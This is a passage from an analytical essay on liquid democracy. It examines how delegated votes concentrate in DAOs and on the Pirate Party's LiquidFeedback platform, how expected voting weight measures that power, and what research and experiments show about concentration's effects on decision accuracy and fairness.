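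Delegates often fail to vote too. The delegates in Hall and Miyazaki's study took part in 33 per cent of votes on average. This average counts all delegates equally, regardless of how many supporters they have. More active delegates received more tokens, so probably less than two-thirds of delegated tokens went unused. But when a major delegate is absent, the votes of everyone who chose that delegate are not cast, as in the simulated failures in Aarau, and the remaining voters' shares grow.

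### Whom holders choose

Hall and Miyazaki found that smaller holders were more likely to delegate, as one would hope from a system meant to help people with little reason to study proposals. But a delegate needs many of these supporters to match one large investor. Accounts that had voted often were also more likely to delegate than those that had not, so delegation appealed less to the majority who did not vote.

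There is fairly good evidence that holders look for competence or effort in delegates. In Uniswap, accounts that had made proposals received about 59 times as many delegated votes as others, mainly because of proposals that succeeded. Wealthier accounts received fewer delegated votes, with each 1 per cent increase in the votes from an account's own tokens associated with a fall of about 1.6 per cent in votes from others. In MakerDAO, *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd* finds that holders gave more votes to delegates who acted in their interest.

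These findings do not rule out that delegators prefer prominent people, because someone whose proposals succeed also becomes well known. The same difficulty arose with the Pirate Party's most active members. The Uniswap sample contains only accounts that had reached the top five, so it cannot show how they differ from capable members whom nobody noticed.

Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, describe a process in which delegates with many votes attract still more. As evidence, they cite the extremely unequal voting power in the DAOs they studied, where Gini coefficients were above 0.94. But a few people who own many tokens could produce the same coefficients, even if nobody chose a delegate because others had.

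### The order of the list

Many holders choose a delegate on Tally, a website that Uniswap, Compound and ENS use. Messias and Ide report that Tally sorts delegates by voting power by default, though visitors can also sort them by number of delegators or at random. They argue that the default directs new votes to the delegates who already have the most, much as a high ranking on Amazon helps a product to sell. They do not test this, but it is plausible, especially given what happened when the British petition site began listing its fastest-growing petitions.

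Hall and Miyazaki compared DAOs that created an online delegation hub with DAOs that did not, before and after the hubs opened. They found that the hubs substantially increased both delegation and voting. In *Liquid Democracy*, a 2025 video for PolicyEd, Hall puts the increase in delegation at roughly 25 per cent. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the hubs, which might not hold if DAOs opened them as part of a wider recruitment drive.

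A hub that brings in more delegators can still direct them all to the same people. Hall therefore recommends not sorting delegates by the votes they already have. That advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the study's result is about having a hub and doesn't show how the order of names affects delegation.

Another way to spread votes is to let token holders split them among several delegates. Of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, only 0x allowed this, and it was also the only one where they saw delegation reduce concentration. One case is weak evidence, and splitting would achieve little if everyone chose the same few delegates. ENS has since introduced tools for splitting votes, so its records may provide a second case.

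### Counting accounts instead of tokens

In a party or a club, a delegate's weight depends on how many people choose them, not on how rich those people are. The rough equivalent in DAO records is the number of accounts that name each delegate. The table uses figures that Messias and Ide collected up to June 2025. ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, stands out from the other two.

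| DAO | Delegations to oneself | Most accounts naming one delegate | Delegates needed for half the voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 29% | 6,614 | 1 |
| Compound | 83% | 344 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 92% | 454 | 16 |

One ENS delegate held half of the voting power, which is counted in tokens. If each account had one vote instead, power would be much less concentrated. It would take 21 delegates to reach half, and the most popular would have about 6 per cent of the votes. With 6,614 votes, that delegate would still be a super-voter by any ordinary standard.

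Most of Uniswap's delegates are holders who delegated to themselves so that they could vote, and nearly all have exactly one supporter. This is why the Gini coefficient for the number of accounts behind each delegate is only 0.08, which Messias and Ide take as a sign of broad support. Among delegates with more than one supporter, the coefficient is 0.71.

These counts support the idea that people choosing freely will settle on the same few delegates, even when delegates cannot pass on the votes they receive. They are less useful for predicting how large a share of the votes someone would get in a political party. On a blockchain, one person can open many accounts, and token holders may choose a delegate to protect an investment, while party members may care more about a delegate's opinions. Party members also cannot buy a thousand votes or rent them out for income, as Curve's members do.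 Low turnout would have the same effect in a party, because that effect is simple arithmetic.

The ban on onward delegation makes DAOs less concentrated than a full liquid democracy might be. If the second and third most popular ENS delegates passed all their votes to the first, that person's share of accounts would rise from about 6 to 15 per cent.

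## Measuring power when members can always vote for themselves

Most of the figures so far are based on the assumption that delegates control the votes delegated to them. On LiquidFeedback, they do so only if the delegator does not vote, because a direct vote suspends the delegation for that issue. The suspension applies to one activity at a time, so a member can join the discussion of a proposal and still leave the final vote to the delegate. Even members who intend to vote on everything have good reason to name a delegate, in case they forget or are busy.

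Counting delegations can be very misleading when members can still vote directly. Suppose 100 members vote on every issue, and all of them name the same colleague as a backup. The colleague has a weight of 101 on paper but never casts more than one vote. Behrens and colleagues point out that a map of delegations doesn't show who will vote, so the person at the end of a path may not be the one who casts the votes.

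Grossi and Nitsche conclude that researchers should measure influence across many issues instead of taking a snapshot of one. Nitsche has an interest in that conclusion because he co-founded LiquidFeedback and sits on the board of the association behind it, according to the Association for Interactive Democracy's profile page, *Andreas Nitsche*. The software's developers founded the association in June 2010, according to LiquidFeedback's project history. The 2026 paper on expected voting weight has five other authors, who work at universities. Anyone can check the formulas, so Nitsche's role matters mainly for how the two papers interpret them.

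### Expected voting weight

Grossi and colleagues assume that on each issue every member delegates with probability p and votes with probability 1 − p, independently of everyone else. A member's expected voting weight is the average number of votes they would cast if they voted. (In Grossi and Nitsche's paper, p is the chance of voting, so the formulas look different.)

If someone delegates to you directly, their vote reaches you with probability p. If there is one person in between, both of them have to stay away, which happens with probability p². A vote that starts d steps away arrives with probability p^d, and adding up these chances gives

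expected voting weight = 1 + Σ p^d, where the sum runs over every member whose delegation path leads to the person.

In the example with ten voters, D, E and F are one step from A, G is two steps away and H is three. If p is 0.5, A's expected weight is 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 2.9, compared with 6 in the snapshot. B's is 1.75. D's is also 1.75, although D cast no votes in the snapshot, because the votes of G and H would stop at D whenever D voted. (The expected weights of all ten members add up to more than ten, since G's vote counts towards both D's and A's.)

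Two extreme cases show how much the shape of the network matters. In the first, m members all delegate directly to one person, the hub. Each of their votes arrives with probability p, so the hub's expected weight is

1 + mp.

In the second, the same number of members form a chain, each delegating to the next. The nearest vote reaches the person at the end with probability p, the next with probability p², and so on, which gives

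1 + p + p² + … + p^m = (1 − p^(m+1)) / (1 − p).

With 100 delegators and p = 0.5, the voter at the hub casts 51 votes on average, and the voter at the end of the chain casts just under 2. Both have a nominal weight of 101, which counts everyone whose path leads to them. The voter at the end of the chain receives so few votes because the last delegator votes directly half of the time and, when they do, casts all the votes that have come down the chain.

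### The link to Random Walk Decay

Expected voting weight equals an existing measure of importance in networks. *Random Walk Decay Centrality* (Wąs, Rahwan and Skibski, 2019) describes a walk that starts at one point in a network and follows its links, with a fixed chance of stopping at each step. A point's Random Walk Decay centrality is the chance that such a walk ever reaches it, added up over all starting points. For delegations, following a link means that a member delegates the vote, and stopping means that the member votes. Wąs and Skibski also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

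PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, uses a similar walk but counts every visit instead of only the first. The two measures agree when there are no cycles. In a cycle, the walk can go round several times, and PageRank counts the same vote each time. Suppose two friends delegate to each other and p is 0.9. PageRank gives each of them a score of 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10, although they have only two votes between them. That is more than the 8.2 it gives a hub with eight direct delegators. Random Walk Decay gives each friend 1.9, the average weight they would cast if they voted.

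PageRank also lets people raise their own scores. In an example by Wąs and colleagues, one point in a network of eight rises from fifth place to second by adding a link to a point that already links to it, while its Random Walk Decay centrality stays the same. Members of a delegation platform could likewise make themselves look more powerful by delegating to one of their own delegators. Grossi and colleagues therefore prefer Random Walk Decay, which is also quick to compute, unlike earlier measures of power in liquid democracy that build on the Banzhaf index.

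### Does onward delegation limit power?

A hub keeps a fraction p of its delegated votes however large it grows. In Grossi and Nitsche's example, someone with 10,000 direct delegations expects to cast 5,001 votes if p is 0.5. Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that direct delegations are more likely than onward ones to build lasting power. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Nitsche called the problem of over-powerful "gurus" "mostly fiction", according to the Association for Interactive Democracy's *PERYCLES Presents Liquid Democracy Research in Paris* (2025). That may be fair for people at the ends of long chains, but not for hubs.

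Popularity produces a network with few long chains to break. In the growth model with a popularity exponent of 2, nearly every delegator chose the leader directly. Expected voting weight would therefore lower the leader's figure only by the share of delegators who cast their own votes.

Grossi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that onward delegation naturally limits power. This is right if the alternative to a chain is a hub with the same number of delegators. But a critic of onward delegation would compare the same delegations with and without it. Suppose 100 members delegate to Ruth, and Ruth delegates to Tom, who has no other delegators. If p is 0.5, Tom's expected weight is 1 + 0.5 × 51, or 26.5. If the platform banned onward delegation and nobody changed their delegate, it would be 1.5. As long as people's choices stay the same, onward delegation can only add to a member's expected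 weight. (It also saves votes, since those of Ruth's delegators would otherwise go unused whenever both they and Ruth were absent.)

Grossi and Nitsche reply that if a platform limited or penalized onward delegation, members would change their choices and delegate directly to whoever they expected to vote, so hubs would grow. If s of Ruth's 100 delegators switched to Tom under the ban, his expected weight would be 1 + p + sp, compared with 1 + p + 100p² without it. The ban would therefore increase Tom's weight only if s were greater than 100p. At p = 0.5, more than 50 of Ruth's delegators would have to switch, and at p = 0.95, more than 95.

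No study has tested whether people would react this way. Most blockchain organisations ban onward delegation and still have very popular delegates, as Grossi and Nitsche would predict, but nobody has compared them with similar organisations that allow it. Several are also an awkward test of the theory because they lack automatic suspension, so holders who have delegated to someone else must move the delegation back to themselves before they can vote.

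### How often delegators vote

Grossi and Nitsche introduce their model with members who vote half the time. The gap between hubs and chains is large at that rate, but it shrinks as members vote less. The table shows both cases with 100 delegators.

| Chance of delegating, p | Hub's expected weight | Expected weight at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 81 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 10.0 |
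| 0.95 | 96 | 19.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63.8 |

A chain of any length delivers at most p / (1 − p) extra votes on average. Grossi and colleagues stress that this is at most one extra vote if members vote directly at least half of the time (p ≤ 0.5). The appendix to Grossi and Nitsche's paper gives the same formula without that condition. A long chain can then deliver an average of up to nine extra votes at p = 0.9 and up to 99 at p = 0.99.

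The German Pirate Party's records suggest that p can be very high. The median member who had delegated at least once voted on 42 of the 3,565 issues Kling and colleagues count, or 1.2 per cent, which would put p at about 0.99. The true p for active members must be lower, because many joined late or left early and could not have voted on everything. Even if they voted ten times as often, p would still be about 0.88.

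Delegation paths are also likely to be much shorter than 100 steps. In the simulations for *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, which used real social networks, depth-first paths averaged five or six steps. A vote five steps away reaches a delegate 3 per cent of the time if p is 0.5, 53 per cent if it is 0.88, and 94 per cent if it is 0.988. So on a platform like the Pirates', a snapshot of delegations may not overstate a delegate's usual weight by much.

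Grossi and Nitsche do consider low participation. They calculate that if members vote only 1 per cent of the time, the person at the end of a very long chain can expect 100 votes, which is less than 1 per cent of any group with more than 10,000 members. But most of those members may neither vote nor have a delegate who does. On the Pirates' platform, proposals drew only about 77 votes each on average, so 100 votes would have been enough to decide many of them, despite being less than 1 per cent of the registered users.

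Grossi and colleagues also acknowledge that members do not all vote equally often. They say that expected voting weight still makes sense when the probabilities differ, although linking it to Random Walk Decay would need a more general version of that measure. A delegate's weight depends on how often their delegators vote themselves, and people who delegate because they have no time for politics probably vote less than others with the same interests. Using one average for the whole membership could therefore underestimate delegates' power.

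### A single contested issue

A voter's expected weight is an average over many issues, so it can understate how often that voter holds a majority. In the ten-voter example with p at 0.9, suppose that A, B and C always vote. A's expected weight is 5.2, which is less than the six votes needed for a majority. But A holds six votes whenever D, E, F, G and H all don't vote themselves, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. A could therefore decide most issues alone.

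Unlike expected voting weight, the Shapley and Banzhaf indices account for the majority threshold. Grossi and Nitsche leave the relationship between their measure and such indices to future work. In the meantime, a platform could publish each member's expected weight and how often that member would hold a majority.

The assumption that members decide independently whether to vote is at least as important. Suppose that half of all issues interest everybody and the other half interest only the person at the end of a chain of 100 delegators. Each delegator votes on half of the issues, so p is 0.5. The person at the end casts one vote on the issues that interest everybody and 101 on the rest, an average of 51. This equals the hub's average, so the chain no longer has an advantage. Expected weight falls steeply along a chain when, on nearly every issue, at least one delegator votes and breaks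 the chain. That is much less likely when the delegators all ignore the same issues.

A hub's average weight is the same whether its delegators decide independently or together, but its weight on a particular issue is far less predictable if they decide together. If 100 direct delegators each decide independently whether to vote, with p at 0.5, the hub casts between 41 and 61 votes on about 96 per cent of issues. If they all vote or all stay away, it casts either 1 or 101. Brill and colleagues, whose model of delegation cycles also uses a fixed chance of voting, say their results describe a long series of elections only if participation is not highly correlated.

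The developers have a reasonable answer for issues that members know to be important. Grossi and Nitsche expect high-stakes decisions to raise participation, and Behrens and colleagues add that higher participation breaks up delegation chains. If delegators voted 80 per cent of the time instead of half, the expected weight of a hub with 100 of them would also fall, from 51 to 21, so super-voters would have less weight on issues that members consider important than on minor ones.

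This protection works only if members recognise that a decision matters before voting closes. A change to the party's rules might look technical, or a payment might come up during the holidays. Most delegators would then not vote themselves, leaving a super-voter with close to their full nominal weight. Grossi and Nitsche recommend expected voting weight as an indicator of sustained power, and a long-run average suits that purpose. But the Pirate Party members who complained about super-voters were also worried about what one person could do on a single occasion.

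## Whether concentration makes decisions less accurate

Even an honest, well-informed super-voter can make a group's decisions less accurate. Most research on this problem assumes a yes-or-no question with a right answer, such as whether a bridge can carry a certain load. Each voter has some probability of voting for the right answer, called their competence, and voters make mistakes independently of one another.

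### Many votes or better ones

If 1,001 people vote independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. On average 551 of them vote correctly, and the number very rarely falls below the 501 needed for a majority. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) states the general result that if such voters are each right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right.

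If all 1,001 voters delegate to one person who is right 70 per cent of the time, the group is right 70 per cent of the time. The decision is much less reliable than a direct vote, even though a more competent person casts every vote, because that person's mistake is enough to make it wrong. Dividing the votes among several equally competent people restores most of the lost accuracy.

| Who casts the 1,001 votes | Votes each | Group is right |
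|---|---|---|
| 1 person, right 70% of the time | 1,001 | 70% |
| 7 people, each right 70% of the time | 143 | 87% |
| 13 people, each right 70% of the time | 77 | 94% |
| 77 people, each right 70% of the time | 13 | 99.99% |
| Everyone, each right 55% of the time | 1 | 99.9% |

So some concentration does no harm. With 77 delegates, the group is slightly more accurate than if everybody votes. If the 1,001 voters were each right only 45 per cent of the time, their majority would nearly always be wrong, and even a single delegate would be much more accurate.

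### Why a star-shaped network defeats delegation

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective*, asked whether any way of delegating is reliably at least as accurate as direct voting. In their model, members can delegate only to people they know who are more competent than they are. These restrictions favor liquid democracy, since they rule out cycles and every delegation passes a vote to a better judge.

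In this model, a delegation mechanism gives each member a probability of voting directly and a probability of delegating to each of their more competent contacts. The mechanism is local if these probabilities depend only on who the member's contacts are and which of them are more competent. For example, delegating to a random more competent contact is local, but a rule that also considers how many votes the contact already has is not.

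"Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective" proves that no local mechanism can meet two conditions at once. The first, positive gain, requires the mechanism to beat direct voting by some fixed margin in at least some large groups. The second, do no harm, requires any loss compared with direct voting to shrink to nothing as groups get larger, whatever the network.

Their example is a star, in which everyone knows one central person and nobody else. The central person is right four times in five, and the others two times in three. If everybody votes, a large group is almost certain to be right. If everybody delegates to the central person, the group is right four times in five, whatever its size. Each member has a good reason to delegate, and none can see that all the others are doing the same.

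The proof also covers rules that avoid this failure by having members vote directly when they know only one better judge. Any mechanism with positive gain must sometimes have people delegate, for example when three of their ten contacts are more competent. One can then build a network in which a great many members are in that position and share the same three better judges, and add enough unconnected voters to make direct voting reliably right, but not by a wide margin. Once many members delegate, the group is wrong whenever all three judges are wrong.

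The theorem doesn't prove that the loss is large. If the three central people are each right three-quarters of the time, they are all wrong one time in 64. That chance stays the same however many people join, which is enough to violate the do-no-harm condition. But a group might accept it if delegation helped in other ways.

Kahng and his co-authors get around their own result with a central procedure that caps how many votes anyone can receive. It meets both conditions if nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 1 and the cap grows with the group, but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the group's size. That growth is very slow. For a group of a million, the square root of the natural logarithm is only 3.7. The condition on competence matters because even a cap of two votes can make the group less accurate when everyone else's votes are certain to cancel out. Suppose the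 result depends on the two remaining people, who are right one time in three and two times in three, and the group needs only one of them to be right. The group is right 7 times in 9 if both vote, but only 6 times in 9 if the weaker delegates to the stronger.

### A guru, followers and partisans

In *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, Caragiannis and Micha (2019) show that the loss can be far larger. Their network has one guru, followers who can delegate only to the guru, and unconnected partisans whose votes are fixed. Followers are right half the time and the guru slightly more often. Since all followers are in the same position, a local mechanism must give each the same probability of delegating.

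If that probability is below a half, let the partisans be so hostile that the right answer wins only if every other vote is correct. Full delegation would succeed whenever the guru was right, a little over half of the time. Under the mechanism, many followers cast their own votes, and at least one of them is almost sure to be wrong, so the group almost always fails. If the probability is a half or more, let the partisans be friendlier, so that the right answer needs slightly less than half of the followers' votes. Direct voting would almost always supply them, but under the mechanism so many followers delegate that the group fails whenever the guru is wrong. Either way, the mechanism is right nearly 50 percentage points less often than the better of direct voting and full delegation.

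In the hostile case, the most concentrated arrangement is the best. Caragiannis and Micha remark that a dictator can be very good at finding the truth, and they give an example in which people should delegate to somebody less competent than themselves. Suppose that, of 1,001 voters, 500 are always wrong, 500 are right 99 per cent of the time and one is right 98 per cent of the time. If everyone votes, the right answer wins only when all 501 good voters choose it, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. If the 500 good voters who are right 99 per cent of the time delegate to the one who is right 98 per cent of the time, the group is right 98 per cent of the time. They also prove that even a planner who knew everyone's competence would have no fast general method for finding the best delegations, or even for coming close.

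Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that these results have little bearing on real platforms. They object in part to an assumption that Caragiannis and Micha add, that people delegate to those who share their hunches, so that someone who is usually wrong would choose someone who is wrong even more often. They argue that people follow trust and reputation, so a student who is lost on a mathematical question would still choose the professor, and that most people choose a delegate before they have any hunch about the issue. This is plausible, although they extrapolate their estimate that 99 per cent of delegations fall outside the assumption from Pirate Party figures that did not measure it. The main result also holds without the assumption, because the proof needs only followers who are right half of the time and a guru who is slightly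 better, and the original model allows that delegation too.

Their other argument is stronger. The damaging networks would be small parts of a much larger electorate. Under the jury theorem, that electorate would still be likely to decide correctly if voters were right more often than not on average and no delegate had too much weight. But they meet the last condition by proposing a limit on weight, so they are defending liquid democracy with a cap.

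### How much concentration is harmless

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) defends liquid democracy without a cap. It expands the 2021 paper by Halpern and colleagues, and analyzes how likely dangerous concentration is when people choose delegates partly at random. Procaccia co-wrote both this paper and the impossibility result.

Delegation provably does no harm in large groups if two conditions hold. The largest weight held by any one person must shrink toward zero as a share of the group as the group grows, and delegation must raise the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed fraction of the group's size.

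The share matters because it limits how far bad luck can move the result. The variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of w² × p(1 − p) over the casting voters, where w is a voter's weight and p their competence. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, and the squared weights add up to no more than the largest weight times the number of votes,

standard deviation of the share of correct votes ≤ ½ × √(largest weight share).

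The standard deviation is at most 10 percentage points if the largest share is 4 per cent, and at most 5 points if it is 1 per cent. If casting voters are right 60 per cent of the time, then in the worst case, where all the weight is in blocks of the largest size, the group is right roughly 84 per cent of the time with a largest share of 4 per cent, and 98 per cent with a largest share of 1 per cent.

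Berinsky and colleagues then show that three models of delegation satisfy both conditions.

| Model | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Limit on the largest weight among n members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone equally likely | Any more competent member, at random | n to some power below 1 |
| Confidence-based | The less competent are more likely to | Anyone, at random | A multiple of log n |
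| General continuous | Everyone equally likely | Anyone, with the more competent favoured | A multiple of log n |

The upward model is the growth model with γ = 0 and members arriving in order of competence. In the confidence-based model, members don't need to know anything about each other. Accuracy improves because less competent members are more likely to stop voting themselves, which leaves the votes with people who are better than average.

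The general model is the most realistic, and its result depends largely on an assumption about how members choose delegates. Members favour competent delegates, but only up to a fixed ratio. The best judge might be five times as likely to be chosen as the worst, whether the group has a hundred members or a million. Delegations someone has already received don't affect their chance of receiving more. Under these conditions, no one can keep attracting a fixed share of the electorate as it grows.

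These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, in which Kahng and his co-authors show that every local mechanism with positive gain fails on some network. Berinsky and colleagues let anybody delegate to anybody, which makes a star-like arrangement extremely unlikely. They can extend their results to networks in which each member's contacts are chosen at random, but those networks don't resemble a star or an electorate in which everyone has heard of the same television personality.

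### Delegation in classrooms and workshops

Berinsky and colleagues also tested how people delegate. In 2022 they ran six experiments with 168 people, in groups of 14 to 50 who already knew one another, for example from classrooms or company workshops. Each topic, such as identifying landmarks or predicting football results, had eight questions. Before seeing them, participants chose whether to answer all eight themselves or delegate them all to a named member of the group. At the end they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare the result with direct voting by the same people.

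Participants delegated a little less than half of the time, with rates from 22 to 80 per cent depending on the topic. Among those who voted, 15 per cent had received one delegation, 6 per cent two and about 5 per cent five or more. In one experiment, a single person received more than half of the votes. The researchers found a concentration of power in only one of 32 cases. The number of people needed to control half of the votes was typically about the square root of the group's size, or about seven in a group of 50.

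More competent people delegated less (a correlation of −0.17) and attracted more delegations (a rank correlation of 0.17). Both correlations are statistically clear but weak. A weak preference for competent delegates is reassuring about concentration, since the general model needs that preference to be moderate, but it also limits how much accuracy delegation can add.

Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy was more likely than direct voting to find the truth. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, are less convinced because there are few data and the improvement in correct answers was not statistically significant. The groups also had at most 50 people, so the results cannot show whether the largest share of votes keeps shrinking in groups of thousands. People in a classroom may also know one another's strengths better than party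 members do.

### Delegation to known experts

Mooers, Casella and colleagues ran two experiments in which everyone knew that the group had experts. Their paper begins with a theorem that a group of any finite size can decide more accurately with some delegation than with everybody voting, if experts are identifiable, some other voters are barely better than a coin toss, and people delegate sparingly.

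A group is most accurate when surprisingly few people delegate. Suppose a group of five has one expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, and the others are each right between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. The group does best if non-experts delegate only when they are right less than about 54 per cent of the time, which means about one non-expert in five. The group is then right 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent if everyone votes and 70 per cent if all the non-experts delegate. With 15 people and three experts, about one non-expert in six should delegate, and accuracy rises only from 83.2 to 84.3 per cent.

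The first experiment used these numbers. Its 300 participants, mostly students, met over Zoom and had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. Each got a hint and was told how reliable it was. In some sessions, non-experts could vote or delegate to a randomly assigned expert, and in others they could vote or abstain. They delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained at close to the best rate. Even among people whose hints were at least 65 per cent reliable, 37 per cent delegated in groups of five and 27 per cent in groups of 15.

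Delegation did worse than universal voting in three of four comparisons, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The researchers therefore resampled their participants to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment, and looked only at decisions where the two systems disagreed. Universal voting did better in about 70 per cent of the repetitions for groups of five and 67 per cent for groups of 15.

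In the second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched moving dots for one second and judged whether the dots that moved together were going left or right. The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members, and the experts were the 20 per cent of each group with the best recent scores. Participants didn't know exactly how accurate they or the experts were. Universal voting again gave the best results at every group size. In the same kind of simulation, it beat delegation in 87 per cent of repetitions for groups of 5, 97 per cent for groups of 15 and 95 per cent for groups of 125.

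These percentages measure how consistently universal voting won, but its margin was small. In groups of five, the two systems gave the same answer at least three-quarters of the time. When they disagreed, universal voting was most likely to be right in about 54 per cent of cases and delegation in 46 per cent. Across all decisions, the difference was about two percentage points.

The group of 125 is the most instructive because it had 25 experts, so nobody became much of a super-voter. Experts were right about 59 per cent of the time and the others 55.5 per cent, although participants believed that experts were right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose half of the 100 non-experts delegate, giving each expert three votes. The expected share of correct votes rises from 56 to 58 per cent, but by a rough calculation the group's chance of deciding correctly falls from 92 to 88 per cent. The experts'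 small advantage doesn't make up for the loss of 50 independent opinions.

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves only with the expert and forget what the other members are doing. Members of the star are in this position, since each sees a better judge but cannot see the other members. In the first experiment, however, participants learned after every round how many others had delegated, and this barely changed their behaviour. Abstaining seems to make people wonder who will vote instead. It also lets weaker judges step aside without giving anybody extra votes.

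### How strongly people favour the same delegates

A growing weight and a shrinking share can go together, so the critics can point to super-voters with ever more votes while the defenders point to groups that become ever more accurate. What matters for accuracy is whether one person's mistake can outweigh everyone else. Suppose a super-voter holds a share s of the votes, and very many others, each right with probability p, cast one vote apiece. When the super-voter is wrong, the share of correct votes is (1 − s) × p, which is less than half if

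s > 1 − 1/(2p).

If the other voters are right 55 per cent of the time, a super-voter with more than about 9 per cent of the votes makes the group wrong whenever the super-voter is wrong. This threshold rises to 17 per cent if the others are right 60 per cent of the time, and to 29 per cent if they are right 70 per cent of the time.

In the growth model with γ at 0, the largest share shrinks towards zero as the group grows, which satisfies the first condition of Berinsky and colleagues. But if nine-tenths of the members delegate, the first voter can still expect about a quarter of the votes in a group of a million. A guarantee about very large groups may therefore arrive too late for any real party. (In the upward model, at least, this first voter is the most competent member.)

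The guarantee can fail if people favor delegates who are already popular. At γ = 2, one person collects nearly every delegated vote, and a group where half the members delegate is about as accurate as that person. The general model of Berinsky and colleagues rules this out by assumption, and their classroom experiments couldn't test it because each participant made only one choice per topic, on a private form. The missing estimate of γ would therefore settle much of the dispute.

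Better information about who is competent might not make decisions more accurate. In simulations by Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, it led everyone to the same representative. Delegation improves accuracy most when people can recognise good judges but do not all choose the same one.

Voters' mistakes are not independent, as Berinsky and colleagues acknowledge, and this weakens the case against super-voters. If misleading news reports lead most voters to the wrong answer on one question in five, direct voting is right at most about 80 per cent of the time, no matter how many people vote. The seven delegates in the first table would be right 87 per cent of the time, as long as the same reports had not misled them.

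## Whether the concentration is unfair, and what limiting it would cost

Members may object to a super-voter even when the group reaches the right answer, because they also care who decides. The best defence of super-voters is that everyone's vote counts exactly once. Nobody has to delegate, anyone may receive delegations, and a member who regrets a delegation can end it.

*The Principles of LiquidFeedback* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2014) compares a delegation to an automatic copy of the delegate's ballot. If eight members asked Alice how she was voting and voted the same way, there would be nine identical ballots, but nobody would say that Alice had nine votes. Delegation produces the same total without the eight members having to ask Alice and fill in their own ballots.

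Blum and Zuber (2016), in *Liquid Democracy: Potentials, Problems, and Perspectives*, count equality among liquid democracy's advantages. As Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023) summarise the argument in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, representative democracy divides citizens into a few who vote on policy and many who can vote only for representatives. Liquid democracy lets every citizen vote on policy. Someone who has delegated to a super-voter can take back their full vote for the next decision, whereas someone unhappy with a member of parliament has to wait for an election.

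Some evidence suggests that members do take their votes back. Martin Haase, the Pirate Party's leading delegate, held about 150 delegations. He told Deseriis that he had lost a significant number of them at least twice, after unpopular decisions.

### Members who did not delegate

This defence works best against complaints from delegators. It is weaker against a complaint from C in the ten-voter example, who votes directly and loses to A's six votes, because C cannot withdraw votes that other people gave to A.

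C might have won if six people had cast the six votes separately. Members of the Pirate Party often disagreed with the delegates they chose, so six separate ballots could easily have split. A defender could reply that C would still have lost if all six people had voted as A did.

A different reply is that equal influence is the wrong goal. Ade, Michelini and Vigiani (2022) discuss proposals to give people voting weight in proportion to their stake in a decision. Measuring everyone's stake before a vote would be very demanding, and they argue that liquid democracy avoids this problem because everybody starts with an equal vote. But a delegate's weight depends on how many people chose them, which may have little to do with their own stake. A television personality could hold 500 votes on a bus route they have never used.

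The right to withdraw is also weaker for one person than for a group. Suppose a delegate casts 60 of 100 votes. If one delegator leaves, the delegate still has a majority with 59. Ten delegators have to leave before the majority disappears, so none of them has much reason to leave first. Dhillon and colleagues show that too much delegation to a few people can be an equilibrium, in which no voter can improve the result by changing only their own choice. They also find that voters can avoid this fairly easily if at least one well-meaning voter is well informed enough, but this result assumes that everybody knows how well informed the others are.

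Behrens and colleagues argue that onward delegation makes a super-voter easier to restrain. In their example, a politician has nine votes, eight of them delegated. If all eight delegators chose the politician directly, five must withdraw to cut the total by more than half. If some of the votes arrive through other people, two withdrawals can be enough, because one of those people takes three other members' votes along. This does restrain the super-voter, but it gives the most control to people in the middle of the path, since a delegator at the start still controls only one vote.

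*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2020) describes proposals to divide scarce speaking time among delegates in proportion to the votes they hold, which would extend a super-voter's influence from voting to debate. A large assembly would not have to hear everyone, but a super-voter's opponents would get less time to persuade delegators to withdraw their votes.

### Competence, fame and friendship

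Ford warns of "accidental dictators", who gain power because many people separately delegate to the same celebrity or ideologue. Other capable members may have little chance of being noticed. In the growth model, members who join early have a similar advantage over equally good members who join later.

The best reply is that liquid democracy still opens the role to more people than elections do. Haase never held party office and told Deseriis that leading the party would have been a full-time job. As a delegate, Haase could influence policy from home and remain a professor.

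In *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy*, Valsangiacomo (2021) also rejects the idea that delegates must be an elite. She draws on the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who describes "gyroscopic" representatives. Such representatives follow their own convictions, and voters choose them because they already share the voters' goals. On this view, a good delegate is someone like the voter who also has the interest, competence and honesty to do the job. Valsangiacomo accepts that some social and psychological types may be more likely to become delegates, so even if everyone has the right to receive votes, their chances of getting them may be unequal.

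Weight earned through competence has one clear moral advantage, which is that even the people who lose the vote may benefit from a better decision. But competence justifies less weight than one might think. For yes-or-no questions with a right answer, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 how much weight each voter should have if they make mistakes independently:

best weight ∝ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right.

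Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time should have about four times the weight of a casting voter who is right 55 per cent of the time, and someone who is right 99 per cent of the time should have about 23 times as much. To deserve 100 times that voter's weight, a delegate would have to be wrong only about once in 500 million decisions. Many political questions have no right answer, so competence cannot determine how much weight anyone should have on them.

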